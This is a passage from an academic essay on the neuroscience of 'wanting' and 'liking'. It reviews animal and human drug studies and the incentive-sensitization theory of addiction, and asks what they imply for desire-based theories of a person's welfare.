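Most of the evidence about "liking" depends on reading facial movements correctly. The brainstem can produce these movements on its own, which is one reason to doubt that reading. Rats whose brainstem is cut off from the rest of the brain still make them, and so do babies born without most of the forebrain. Berridge and Robinson accept that these reactions almost certainly occur without any feeling.

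In an intact animal, though, the forebrain controls which reaction a taste produces. Small injections into the nucleus accumbens can change the reaction, and so can learning. After a sweet taste has been followed by illness, rats whose brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain don't switch from licking to gaping at it. The dopamine-depleted rats did switch, so their reactions still reflected the forebrain's evaluation of the taste. Rats also lick at very salty water when they need salt and gape at it when they don't, whereas a simple reflex would produce the same response every time.

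Some critics suggested that the reactions show what a food tastes like to the rat, not how pleasant it is. If illness made a sweet drink taste bitter, gaping would be a response to bitterness. But people who develop an aversion to a sweet food after illness report that it tastes as sweet as before and has become unpleasant. Hungry people likewise say that sweet things are more pleasant but no sweeter. The critics may have a better case with salt, because salt deficiency seems to change how strong salt tastes.

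The evidence therefore supports treating the reactions as a sign of how the brain evaluates a taste. It leaves open whether the rat also feels pleasure, and Berridge and Robinson say that the test doesn't measure subjective experience. LeDoux doubts that science can ever determine whether animals feel anything. Berridge has replied that nobody can be certain of another person's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals would be a double standard. This is a fair answer to someone who rules out animal pleasure, but it doesn't show that a rat feels anything when it licks its paws. Hedonists who think that only felt enjoyment benefits anyone can take the reactions as indirect evidence at best.

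### One process or two

A double dissociation between "wanting" and "liking" requires one change that affects only "wanting" and another that affects only "liking". The mutant mice are an example of the first, since they showed more "wanting" but no more "liking". Examples of the second are harder to find, because most things that increase "liking", including opioids and diazepam, also make normal animals eat more. The best example in Berridge and Robinson's review involves rats with damage to the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and appetite. When these rats needed salt, they showed the usual increase in "liking" for it but did not consume more of it. The damage also cut nerve fibers that pass through the region, so it is uncertain which part of the damage caused this result.

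These results show that facial reactions and pursuit are not interchangeable measures of a single quantity, but they don't by themselves show that the brain evaluates rewards twice. The brain might compute one value for sugar and send it separately to the face and the legs, so that either response could fail while the other still worked. The rats with an electrode in the hypothalamus are harder to explain this way, because they ate more while gaping more. If a single value controlled both responses, the stimulation must also have distorted at least one of the outgoing signals.

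On Boyd's account, "wanting" and "liking" are two natural kinds only if each has its own family of properties that occur together for a reason, so separate mechanisms are not enough. The case for "wanting" is good, because manipulating the same brain systems can increase three different behaviors: attraction to a cue, work for the cue alone and bursts of effort when the cue appears. The case for "liking" is narrower, because nearly all of the evidence comes from reactions to tastes. Rats make no equivalent facial expression for play or company, so the test can't show whether the same hotspots make those pleasant too. There may also be more than two kinds. Berridge and Robinson count learning as a third component of reward, and Salamone's results suggest that willingness to make an effort might be another.

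Even so, the separation makes it harder to infer an animal's pleasure from what it does. The facial reactions suggest that the stimulated rat did not enjoy its food more than usual and that the rat without dopamine still felt some enjoyment. Someone who saw only how much each rat ate would conclude the opposite in both cases.

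## Whether the two separate in people

Researchers can give healthy volunteers a pill that raises or blocks dopamine or opioids throughout the brain, but they can't destroy the volunteers' dopamine neurons or inject an opioid into a cubic millimeter of brain, as they can in rats. Unlike rats, volunteers can say how much they want and enjoy something. If the animal findings carry over, blocking dopamine should make people pursue rewards less but enjoy them as much as before. Blocking opioids should reduce both pursuit and enjoyment, because opioids increase eating as well as "liking" in rats.

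Several human studies fit the prediction about opioids. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which people given drugs that stimulate opioid receptors found the highest-calorie food on offer more pleasant, liked the most attractive faces more, and worked harder to look at them. A drug that blocks these receptors reduced men's pleasure in erotic pictures. In another study, blocking dopamine receptors weakened people's motivation to get immediate rewards. But human studies have rarely measured both pursuit and enjoyment of the same reward in the same task, which a test of the animal theory requires.

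### Working for chocolate milk

Korb and colleagues designed an experiment to do this. They gave each of 131 healthy volunteers one of three pills: 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 dopamine receptors; 50 mg of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors; or a placebo. The volunteers then worked for sips of chocolate-flavored milk and for gentle strokes on the forearm. In each round, a volunteer learned which reward was on offer, rated how much she wanted it, and squeezed a handgrip. The harder she squeezed, the more likely she was to get it. Afterward she rated how much she liked what she got. Electrodes on her face recorded activity in the muscles used to smile and frown.

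| Group | Effort for milk (% of maximum grip) | Effort for touch (% of maximum grip) | Slope of smiling against rated liking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo | 80.2 | 76.1 | +5.7 |
| Amisulpride | 75.0 | 78.3 | +0.6 |
| Naltrexone | 73.5 | 73.8 | −7.9 |

Both drugs reduced the effort people made to get milk. Muscle weakness doesn't explain this, because the three groups had about the same maximum grip and amisulpride did not reduce effort for touch. Yet neither drug had a detectable effect on what people said they wanted or liked. A statistical model predicted these ratings better when it left out the drugs.

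The smiles seem to support the animal theory. People on the placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more, while people on naltrexone smiled less at those rewards, as if the drug had dulled their reaction. *Facial mimicry is not modulated by dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism* reports a companion experiment in which people on the same two drugs still copied the happy and angry expressions they saw in videos, which makes it less likely that the drugs simply stiffened people's faces.

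But after correction for the number of tests, the difference in smiling among the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), although a second, Bayesian analysis supported it. Smiling was also barely related to liking in the amisulpride group, as in the naltrexone group, and the two groups did not differ significantly. So the experiment doesn't establish that opioids, but not dopamine, affect this reaction. Both drugs also made people frown more while they waited for milk, which Korb and colleagues interpret as a sign that they looked forward to it less.

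Giving people an opioid has not produced the opposite result. *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood* describes an experiment with a similar handgrip task and facial recordings, but with touch as the reward. Morphine had no significant effect on effort or facial reactions.

### Wanting candles and batteries

A second experiment with the same drugs and doses found that naltrexone lowered ratings of wanting but not of liking. Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, asked 116 volunteers in a brain scanner to rate how much they wanted and liked 40 everyday items, such as candles and batteries. Naltrexone lowered the average wanting rating from 4.9 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale, about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47). The average liking rating was 5.2 with or without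 the drug. Amisulpride had no significant effect on either rating.

So the opioid blocker separated wanting from liking, though it should have reduced both, and the dopamine blocker had no measurable effect. Soutschek and colleagues suggest that their liking ratings may have been insensitive because people could not use the items while rating them. Someone who says she likes an unlit candle is giving an opinion of it and may not be enjoying anything at the time.

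Amisulpride's effects may have been weak because the dose was low. Korb and colleagues estimate that 400 mg a day occupies about 70 percent of D2 receptors after two weeks. Soutschek and colleagues put the figure for the dose at 85 percent, compared with 95 percent of the main opioid receptors for naltrexone. By comparison, the most depleted rats had lost 99 percent of their dopamine. Amisulpride increases dopamine signaling at lower doses, and 400 mg is near the bottom of the range that reduces it. The drug did affect the same volunteers' responses to reward cues and their choices between sooner and later rewards, but they did those tasks later in the day, when it had had more time to act.

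The scans measured how closely activity in the striatum, a deep region that includes the nucleus accumbens, varied with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. When people judged how much they wanted an item, this coupling was stronger for items they wanted more, and naltrexone strengthened the pattern. Soutschek and colleagues speculate that naltrexone helps the prefrontal region restrain the striatum's response to tempting things. But the change in coupling did not significantly account for the drop in wanting ratings (p = 0.06), and they warn against treating that change as the cause.

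### Dopamine and the pleasure of music

The most direct challenge to the animal theory comes from a study of music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) tested 27 healthy people in three sessions at least a week apart. Participants took levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, in one session; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, in another; and a placebo in the third. They rated their pleasure during and after each song and said how much of their own money they would spend on it. The researchers also recorded skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal that rises with sweating.

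Levodopa increased both the pleasure people took in the music and their motivation to hear and buy it, and risperidone reduced both. The animal theory predicts a change in motivation only. Risperidone can cause drowsiness, which might dull any enjoyment, but that wouldn't explain why levodopa increased it. Each person was compared with herself, so differences in taste couldn't hide a drug's effect. The experiment is good evidence that dopamine affects how much people enjoy music. One of the researchers, Antoni Rodríguez Fornells, went too far when he said of enjoying music and paying for it, in a University of Barcelona press release, that "it all depends on the released dopamine". A drug that acts on dopamine can change a pleasure even if dopamine isn't the only source of that pleasure.

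Members of the same group then ran almost the same task with opioid drugs. In *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure*, Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues (2023) gave 21 people oxycodone (which stimulates opioid receptors), naltrexone and a placebo in separate sessions. They listened to 45-second excerpts, half from their own favorite music, and pressed buttons to report no pleasure, low pleasure, high pleasure or chills. They could also bid up to €1.99 for songs the researchers had chosen.

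The drugs had no significant effect on pleasure, chills or bids. A Bayesian analysis strongly favored no effect on pleasure and chills but was inconclusive for bids. However, skin conductance rose more after oxycodone than after naltrexone at moments of high pleasure, and also when people won larger sums of money in a separate game.

For music, then, dopamine drugs changed how much pleasure people reported, and opioid drugs changed only a bodily reaction. Other opioid studies have had mixed results. In *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, Mallik, Chanda and Levitin (2017) analyzed data from 15 people and found that naltrexone reduced their pleasure in both neutral music and music they loved, which suggests a general dulling. Mas-Herrero and colleagues also cite a study of 49 people in which naltrexone reduced pupil widening during chills but did not change reported pleasure.

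A defender of the animal theory can answer that the pleasure of a song depends on paying attention, remembering what came before and anticipating what comes next, and that dopamine contributes to all of these. A drug that sharpened a reader's memory might help her enjoy a detective novel by letting her follow the clues, but that would not show that memory is pleasure. Mas-Herrero and colleagues similarly suggest that music reaches the opioid system through dopamine. But if the opioid system then produced the felt pleasure, naltrexone should have reduced it, and in their experiment it did not. The defender could add that a pill reaches the whole brain. In rats, opioid drugs increase "liking" at one site in the nucleus accumbens and reduce it at another, so their effects on a person's pleasure might partly cancel out.

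Another group needs to replicate the dopamine result. The closest follow-up, *Dopamine modulations of reward-driven music memory consolidation*, came from the same researchers and addressed a different question. They gave 29 people a dopamine precursor, a dopamine blocker (risperidone) and a placebo, and played them unfamiliar music. Ferreri and Rodriguez-Fornells explain in *Memory modulations through musical pleasure* that people on the placebo better remembered the pieces they had enjoyed more, and that risperidone weakened this link. This supports a role for dopamine in how musical pleasure affects memory, but it doesn't replicate the finding that dopamine drugs change the pleasure itself.

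Recent brain imaging has not settled whether the two separate in people. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025) reports that music people enjoy engages the opioid system, and *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that music engages a dopamine system too. Scans can show that both systems are active while people listen, but testing whether the pleasure depends on either requires an intervention.

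### What a rating measures

The experiments with milk and with everyday items both asked people to rate wanting and liking separately, but people may not be able to do so. In the study of everyday items, the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.71, so each accounted for about half the variation in the other. When Soutschek and colleagues first searched the brain scans for activity that tracked one rating independently of the other, they found none in the striatum. When they instead assigned the shared variation to one of the ratings, activity in the striatum tracked that rating, whether it was wanting or liking.

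A high correlation between the two leaves less independent variation for a drug study to detect, and it raises the possibility that people answer both questions from the same general impression of an item. It doesn't prove that the two are one thing, since people's heights and weights are also correlated.

People can also answer the question "How much do you want this?" by reporting cognitive desire. A man may give batteries a high rating because his flashlight is dead, even though batteries don't attract him. "Wanting" in Berridge's sense might show up better in how hard he squeezes a handgrip. This would explain why Korb and colleagues found changes in effort without changes in rated wanting. Soutschek and colleagues report a wider pattern in which dopamine drugs tend to change what people do for a reward but have little or no effect on what they say about it. The pattern also fits the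 rival view that dopamine governs how much effort an animal will exert. On that view, the volunteers on amisulpride wanted the milk as much as ever but were less willing to work for it.

Berridge describes an experiment in which people's behavior and reports diverged without any drug. Thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After the happy faces they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it, and after the angry faces they did the reverse, but their mood ratings stayed the same. He concludes that an emotional reaction they didn't feel had changed how much they "wanted" the drink. However, the experiment separates motivation from reported mood, which is different from enjoyment of the drink. Berridge also cites evidence that paying close attention to a pleasure can weaken it, which is a worry for any study that asks for a rating every minute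 or so.

If ratings are too crude to register a drop in "wanting" that is visible in people's grip, they may also be too crude to register a drop in pleasure. Unchanged ratings of chocolate milk would then be weak evidence that blocking dopamine doesn't affect enjoyment. Naltrexone also left those ratings unchanged, although according to the theory it should have lowered them. The music study is more informative because its ratings did change, in opposite directions with opposite drugs.

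Measures that rely less on self-report also have problems. People smile out of politeness, and they sweat from fear as well as from delight. The most common indirect measure of attitudes is the Implicit Association Test, which infers how favorably people regard something from how quickly they sort words and pictures. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, report that the test's average correlation with behavior was 0.27 in one analysis of many studies and 0.14 in another. They argue that these correlations may be low partly because the test measures liking, while behavior often follows wanting. Some newer tests try to measure wanting instead.

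### A gap that appears under disturbance

One theory of the healthy brain gives a reason to expect wanting and pleasure to stay together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) describes motivation as the state in which someone acts to get a reward she expects, and emotion as the state that getting or missing the reward produces. Both depend on the value her brain gives the reward. In Rolls's account, the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, computes this value, and the anterior cingulate cortex learns which action will obtain the reward. If a person eats until she is full, the value of food falls, and she won't work for it the next time someone offers it.

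If wanting normally follows reward value in this way, the gaps could come largely from artificial interference or illness disrupting a system that otherwise works as one. The animal experiments used toxins, electrodes and mutations, and the human experiments used drugs. Some of the most striking human cases are patients with Parkinson's disease who develop compulsions while taking dopamine drugs.

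Rolls does recognize one ordinary exception. An action repeated often enough can become a habit that continues even when its reward has lost its value, and the person may feel very little while doing it. A smoker who lights a cigarette while talking on the phone may be acting this way. But such a habit is an automatic response to a situation, and the smoker doesn't have to be attracted to the cigarette, so it isn't an example of "wanting" without "liking".

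A better reply is that a real division in a mechanism may show only when something goes wrong. Most cars have two hydraulic brake circuits that work from a single pedal. The circuits act together on every ordinary drive, so a driver may learn that there are two only when one leaks, even though both were there from the start.

If two measures reflect separate mechanisms, different interventions should tend to split them in the same way. A single split is not enough to show this, because an intervention can also disrupt a system with no separate parts, though the results would vary from one disruption to the next. The rat experiments fit the first pattern fairly well, since several unrelated interventions changed how much the animals sought or ate without a matching change in their facial reactions. The human results are less consistent. The split was between effort and ratings for chocolate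 milk, between two kinds of rating for household items, and between ratings and sweating for music.

The reply also leaves open how often wanting and liking separate in healthy people who have taken no drug. Soutschek's group had previously found that winning or losing an item in a game affected wanting and liking differently. In the 2021 study, people again liked items less if they had lost them than if they had won them, and they wanted both about equally, but the difference between the effects on liking and wanting was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

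The animal finding carries over to people only in part. Pursuit and enjoyment probably depend on partly different processes in people, because human brains share much of the relevant anatomy with rats' and drugs can change people's effort without changing their reported enjoyment. It is much less certain that dopamine drives pursuit in people without affecting pleasure. That may be roughly true for food but not for music, or the studies may have been too small and their measures too crude to tell. A stronger test would be to give the same people dopamine and opioid drugs, separately and together, and record their effort, ratings and facial reactions for both sweet tastes and songs.

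## What addiction shows about desire and a person's good

The drugs in the chocolate-milk and music experiments altered people's dopamine for a few hours, but addictive drugs may alter it for years. Robinson and Berridge based a theory of addiction on that possibility. Their theory would explain why a smoker's craving can keep growing when her enjoyment doesn't. Such cravings are a problem for desire theories of welfare. If satisfying a desire benefits a person, satisfying a stronger one should benefit her more, yet few people think a cigarette does a smoker more good as her addiction grows.

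### From the first doses to relapse

In their 2025 review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge describe what older theories failed to explain. People get addicted to nicotine, which gives little pleasure, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal symptoms. Many people complete a detoxification program, recover from withdrawal, and start using drugs again months or years later.

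Their explanation begins with sensitization, in which a person comes to respond more to the same dose of a drug. This is the opposite of tolerance. In the 1980s, researchers found that repeated doses of amphetamine or cocaine made rats increasingly active and released increasing amounts of dopamine in their brains. The effect depended partly on the gaps between doses. Some rats became much more sensitized than others, depending on their genes, sex, hormones and past stress. The change could last for months or years after the final dose.

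Robinson and Berridge combined these findings with their taste experiments. If dopamine produces "wanting" but not pleasure, a sensitized person should feel a stronger pull toward the drug without enjoying it more. She should also feel drawn to the people, places and objects she has learned to associate with it.

A sensitized dopamine system overreacts to cues, or to vividly imagining the drug, but it isn't overactive all the time. It overreacts mostly in settings where the person has used the drug. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel no craving during a long flight until it is nearly over. Stress and excitement can strengthen the reaction.

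A man who gave up cocaine two years ago may have no withdrawal symptoms and seldom think about the drug at work. If he gets a promotion, goes out to celebrate, and runs into the friend who used to sell him cocaine, he may feel a sudden, intense urge to take it, even though he is happy and doesn't expect to enjoy it much. He might resist the urge that night and on many others, but giving in once could start a binge.

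Robinson and Berridge don't claim that this explains all drug use. They report that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 percent of people given opioids for pain develop a drug problem. Many heavy users take drugs to fit in, to have fun or to feel less anxious, and may never become sensitized. Under the theory, addicted people can also still enjoy the drug. Critics have thought that the theory requires enjoyment to fall, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame, because a figure in the original 1993 paper showed enjoyment falling as "wanting" rose.

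### Sensitization in people

Researchers can estimate dopamine release in a living person by injecting a radioactive tracer that attaches to the same receptors as dopamine. When the brain releases more dopamine, less of the tracer can attach, and a scanner detects the drop. *Dopamine cross-sensitization between psychostimulant drugs and stress in healthy male volunteers* describes an experiment in which eight men took three doses of amphetamine and nine took a placebo. All of them did a stressful task in the scanner before the first dose and again two weeks after the last. In the second scan, stress released more dopamine across the whole striatum in the amphetamine group, while the placebo group showed smaller and more limited changes. The same researchers had already found that repeated amphetamine doses could release progressively more dopamine.

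So a few doses can sensitize people as well as rats, both to the drug and to stress. Robinson and Berridge say that the effect lasts for years in people, although the human study they cite retested volunteers after only one year. None of these men was addicted. In people with addictions, some scans have found an exaggerated dopamine response and others a weak one. Robinson and Berridge think the setting explains much of the difference, because being in a laboratory can suppress a sensitized response just as being on an airplane suppresses craving. Cocaine users showed a large response in a study that let them prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not in a study that didn't. This explanation is plausible, but researchers could use it to dismiss almost any negative result unless they specify in advance which settings should produce the response.

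One study followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more after a test drink, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. This fits the theory, since wanting grew and enjoyment did not. But these drinkers still enjoyed alcohol a great deal, unlike the smoker who barely enjoys her cigarettes, so a hedonist can't say that their drinking gave them no pleasure.

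In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for an injection of salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to produce any pleasure they could report or any measurable change in the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge count this as "wanting" without conscious desire or conscious pleasure.

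### Compulsions caused by medication

Some of the best human evidence comes from people who take drugs as medical treatment rather than for pleasure. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it with levodopa or with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Untreated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or gamble compulsively. During treatment, some begin to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex in ways they never did before.

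*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, the estimated chance of developing one within five years was 46.1 percent. It was 51.5 percent for patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4 percent for those who never had. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders, which makes it more likely that the agonists caused them. Levodopa was not strongly associated with the disorders.

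A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found a much lower rate. It reports these disorders in 12.7 percent of 613 patients, compared with 1.6 percent of 179 people without Parkinson's. It used a screening questionnaire and did not count new cases over five years, as the earlier study did, so the two studies' rates measure different things. Both found that the risk increased with the dose of dopamine agonists.

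*Cue-induced striatal dopamine release in Parkinson's disease-associated impulsive-compulsive behaviours* (2011) compared brain scans of 11 Parkinson's patients who had compulsions with scans of seven who didn't. After a dose of levodopa, pictures related to rewards reduced a tracer's binding in the lower striatum by 16.3 percent in the first group and 5.8 percent in the second, compared with neutral pictures. The groups responded to levodopa in the same way when they saw neutral pictures, so they differed only with reward cues, as the theory predicts.

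A few patients become addicted to the medication itself, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. In *Compulsive drug use linked to sensitized ventral striatal dopamine transmission*, Evans, Pavese and colleagues (2006) scanned eight of these patients and eight other people with Parkinson's. Levodopa released more dopamine in the lower striatum of the addicted patients. The amount released was related to how much they said they wanted the drug but not to how much they said they liked it. With so few patients, the lack of a relation to liking could easily be due to chance.

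One of Corvol's results fits the theory less well. The compulsions gradually disappeared after patients stopped taking dopamine agonists, whereas sensitization is supposed to outlast the drug. Perhaps these patients remain sensitized but no longer have enough dopamine activity for the sensitization to show. A simpler explanation is that the medication produces excessive "wanting" only while it stimulates the receptors. If so, their compulsions are good evidence that dopamine can drive compulsive pursuit, but weaker evidence for the lasting change that is supposed to explain relapse.

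### Heroin and the limits of the theory

Most of the original evidence for the theory came from stimulants. Critics doubt that it covers heroin, because a 50-milligram injection gave people addicted to heroin a euphoric high without any detectable release of dopamine. That result supports the claim that dopamine isn't the source of pleasure, but it leaves unclear how heroin could sensitize a dopamine system it doesn't activate.

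Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the people in that study were taking methadone and were scanned 24 hours after their last dose, when tolerance can hide sensitization. The scans are also insensitive. In people who had used opioids but weren't dependent on them, morphine reduced tracer binding by only 8 to 9 percent, which may reflect roughly a fivefold increase in dopamine. In another study, several reward regions, including the nucleus accumbens, responded more to pictures of drugs than to pictures of appetizing food in heroin users, and more to the food pictures in other people. Robinson and Berridge concede that the human evidence on opioids and dopamine is scant and somewhat contradictory.

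*Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* uses such disputes to support the claim in its title. On Boyd's account, addiction would be a natural kind if a common mechanism explained why its typical features occur together. The paper argues that no proposed mechanism explains addiction to every class of drug, and that scientists would predict more by studying addiction to particular substances. If the paper is right, a theory of welfare that disregards "addictive desires" may be disregarding several different kinds of desire.

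### Relief, habit or choice

For much of the twentieth century, the standard view was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. A morning cigarette, for example, relieves the irritability that built up overnight. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people use drugs to avoid withdrawal, but they deny that withdrawal is the main problem, because curing it does not cure addiction. They cite a study in which people who stopped using cocaine had modest, fairly short-lived symptoms and no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days.

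Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, defends a more flexible version. He thinks people take drugs because they expect the drugs to be worth having, and that they expect more from drugs when they feel bad. In one experiment, smokers chose between earning tobacco and earning chocolate, then smoked until they had had enough. The researchers then put some of them in a good mood, and these smokers chose tobacco less often. Those whose mood the researchers managed to worsen chose it more often than before, despite having just smoked. Hogarth also lists about 30 studies in which using drugs to cope with bad feelings helped explain why people with trauma or psychiatric symptoms were more dependent. Most of these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show which came first.

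Sensitization could produce the same result in the unhappy smokers, because stress strengthens the urges that cues trigger. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could convince some of the smokers that a cigarette would not improve their mood. This belief should lead them to choose tobacco less if they were smoking for relief, but should make little difference if stress had made tobacco more attractive.

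Hogarth also objects that if reactions to drug cues drove addiction, as theories like Robinson and Berridge's claim, people who react more strongly should be more dependent, but they are not reliably so. Robinson and Berridge point to relapse. In an analysis of many studies, each one-unit rise in measures of craving and reactions to cues more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. Heroin users whose attention was more strongly drawn to heroin cues were also more likely to relapse within three months. Both sides could be right if reactions to cues matter more for whether someone starts again than for how much they use.

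Habit theorists argue that repeated drug use turns a deliberate choice into a habit. Researchers test for habits by making a reward less valuable and seeing whether an animal still works for it. In four experiments, rats learned one response for a drug and another for food. When the researchers reduced the value of each reward, for instance by pairing it with sickness, the rats worked less for the food but as hard as before for the drug.

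People mostly don't behave this way. Hogarth counts 11 tests in which smokers, drinkers or cocaine users learned to earn rewards or avoid something unpleasant. The researchers then changed what one of the responses was worth. In eight tests, drug users adjusted as well as other people, and more dependent users did as well as less dependent ones. In the other three, the drug users who failed to adjust had also learned less about how the task worked, so they may have been confused or bored.

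Robinson and Berridge add that a habit such as absentmindedly lighting a cigarette isn't compulsive. People addicted to illegal drugs also have to find money, a dealer and a place to meet. This often means solving a new problem every day, which no fixed routine could do. Some habit theorists now say that addictive habits have a special "must do" quality. Robinson and Berridge answer that this quality sounds like intense motivation, which their own theory explains.

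The dispute over habit continues. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of compulsion used in animal experiments doesn't match what doctors see in patients. In reply, *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* (Ersche, 2024) argues that Heinz and colleagues stress how addiction differs from obsessive-compulsive disorder and overlook what the two have in common.

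Other critics think addicted people make choices much as everyone else does. The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that most people who become addicted eventually quit, usually without treatment and often for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a job or being a better parent. He explained their drug use by how people compare options. The invented numbers below show how good a day would be for someone, depending on what she did that day and in the weeks before.

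| Recent weeks | A day without the drug | A day with the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No drug use | 8 | 10 |
| Heavy drug use | 3 | 5 |

On any given day, taking the drug is better by 2 points. If she decides one day at a time, she will always take it, and her days will soon be worth 5 instead of the 8 they would be worth if she abstained. This explanation doesn't require a special compulsion. She could escape by choosing between whole ways of life, as people may do when a new job or a child makes them quit.

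Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, asks readers to imagine being addicted. According to a Publishers Weekly review, she rejects the idea that drugs rewire the brain until their use becomes involuntary, and doubts that any single theory fits everyone. Her title suggests that isolation and a lack of alternatives may explain drug use as much as the drug does. Hogarth's review of animal research gives this some support. Only some rats mostly choose a drug when they could have food instead, and the chance of company can also change their choices.

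Robinson and Berridge accept that many drug users quit by their thirties or forties, and that addicted people respond to incentives and can often resist. Addiction isn't compulsive in the sense of Aristotle's example, a man carried off by a strong wind. But they think another kind of compulsion distorts a person's choices instead of overriding them. A starving person becomes obsessed with food, dreams about it and can hardly take her eyes off it. She might still refuse a meal if someone threatened her, but it would be odd to say she was choosing in the usual way.

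This disagreement is partly about the word "compulsion". The more substantial issue is whether people can pursue a drug more than the value they expect from it would explain. Heyman and Hogarth have difficulty explaining the cocaine users who preferred a button they believed was worthless. Habit theorists could explain this, since a reward can strengthen a response without the person knowing. The Parkinson's patients are harder for habit theorists to explain, because dopamine drugs gave them urges to do things they had not done repeatedly before.

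Robinson and Berridge suggest that people who quit easily were never strongly sensitized. This could become circular if quitting easily is the only evidence of weak sensitization. Their 2026 paper suggests a way to avoid this. Opioid cues should release more dopamine in people who stay addicted than in casual users who can stop when they wish, and researchers could measure that release before anyone tried to quit.

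### Does satisfying a craving do any good?

An experiment on rats shows the problem for desire theories clearly. Researchers stimulated a rat's amygdala whenever the rat came near a metal rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normally, a rat touches such a rod once or twice and then avoids it. These rats kept touching it despite the shocks, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge found no sign that the shocks had become pleasant. If "wanting" is a kind of desire and satisfying any desire is good, then each shock was to some extent good for the rat.

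Most desire theorists would reject that conclusion, and they could do so by counting only cognitive desires, meaning conscious goals. The brain does seem to treat these differently from "wanting", so the restriction would follow a real division. But it wouldn't exclude the desires behind most addictive behavior in people. If the smoker runs out of cigarettes at night, she may look up which shops are open, drive to one and buy a pack. Her craving has given her a conscious goal, and she pursues it intelligently.

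Heathwood argues that a desire theorist can accept that satisfying an addictive desire is good in itself. Smoking is still bad for the smoker overall, because it frustrates her stronger and more numerous desires to breathe easily, save money and live to see her grandchildren. This is a reasonable account of cigarettes, but it doesn't help with Parfit's drug, which costs nothing and need not frustrate any other desire.

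In later work, Heathwood distinguished two senses of wanting. In the first, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, as Quinn's man "wants" to turn on radios. In the second, she finds the thing appealing and is drawn to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood holds that only desires in the second sense affect welfare. A man who goes to a dull meeting out of duty wants to attend only in the first sense, so on his view, getting what he wants does not in itself benefit the man.

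Whether this excludes cravings depends on what counts as attraction. Incentive salience is a form of attraction, and it can lead cocaine users to search the floor for pebbles that look like bits of the drug. If this form counts, sensitization gives people more of the desires that matter for welfare, whereas a desire theorist needs to exclude those cravings.

Heathwood could answer that attraction also requires the prospect to seem appealing, and that a reluctant smoker feels dragged toward a cigarette that doesn't appeal to her. Neuroscientists might test for this difference by, for example, measuring whether people enjoy imagining the thing they want. If they found it, the division would be real in the brain, although a theory that counted only desires with pleasure built in would be somewhat closer to hedonism. Such a theory would still count much addiction as beneficial, since the drinkers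 in the ten-year study went on liking alcohol and presumably looked forward to it.

### What a better-informed self would want

Another approach counts only the desires a person would have under better conditions. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers all the relevant facts. The smoker would picture her lungs, her bank balance and her daughter's worried face to see whether her desire to smoke faded.

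There is some evidence that information changes what addicted people choose. In one experiment Hogarth reviews, smokers chose tobacco less often after reading health warnings. But Brandt's procedure may not work on a sensitized craving. The relevant facts include what a cigarette is like, and vividly imagining a drug can trigger "wanting". Considering the facts could therefore make the craving stronger, and Brandt would count a craving that survived as rational.

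Peter Railton's version avoids this difficulty. He asked what a person would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed. An adviser who knew everything about the smoker's life could understand her craving without sharing it, and would probably want her to be rid of it.

This version needs a reason to trust the adviser over the woman who has the craving, and the brain doesn't provide one. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to starvation because both can produce an overwhelming "want" that takes over a person's attention and plans. But eating is very good for a starving woman, and an adviser who felt no hunger would be wrong to dismiss her desire because it was so intense. To give the right advice in both cases, he has to know that food will restore her health and that cigarettes will damage the smoker's, and he has to care about health. Researchers can measure how much a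 desire changes with new information or a full stomach, but they can't tell from this which conditions make a desire a good guide to someone's welfare.

### Wanting not to want

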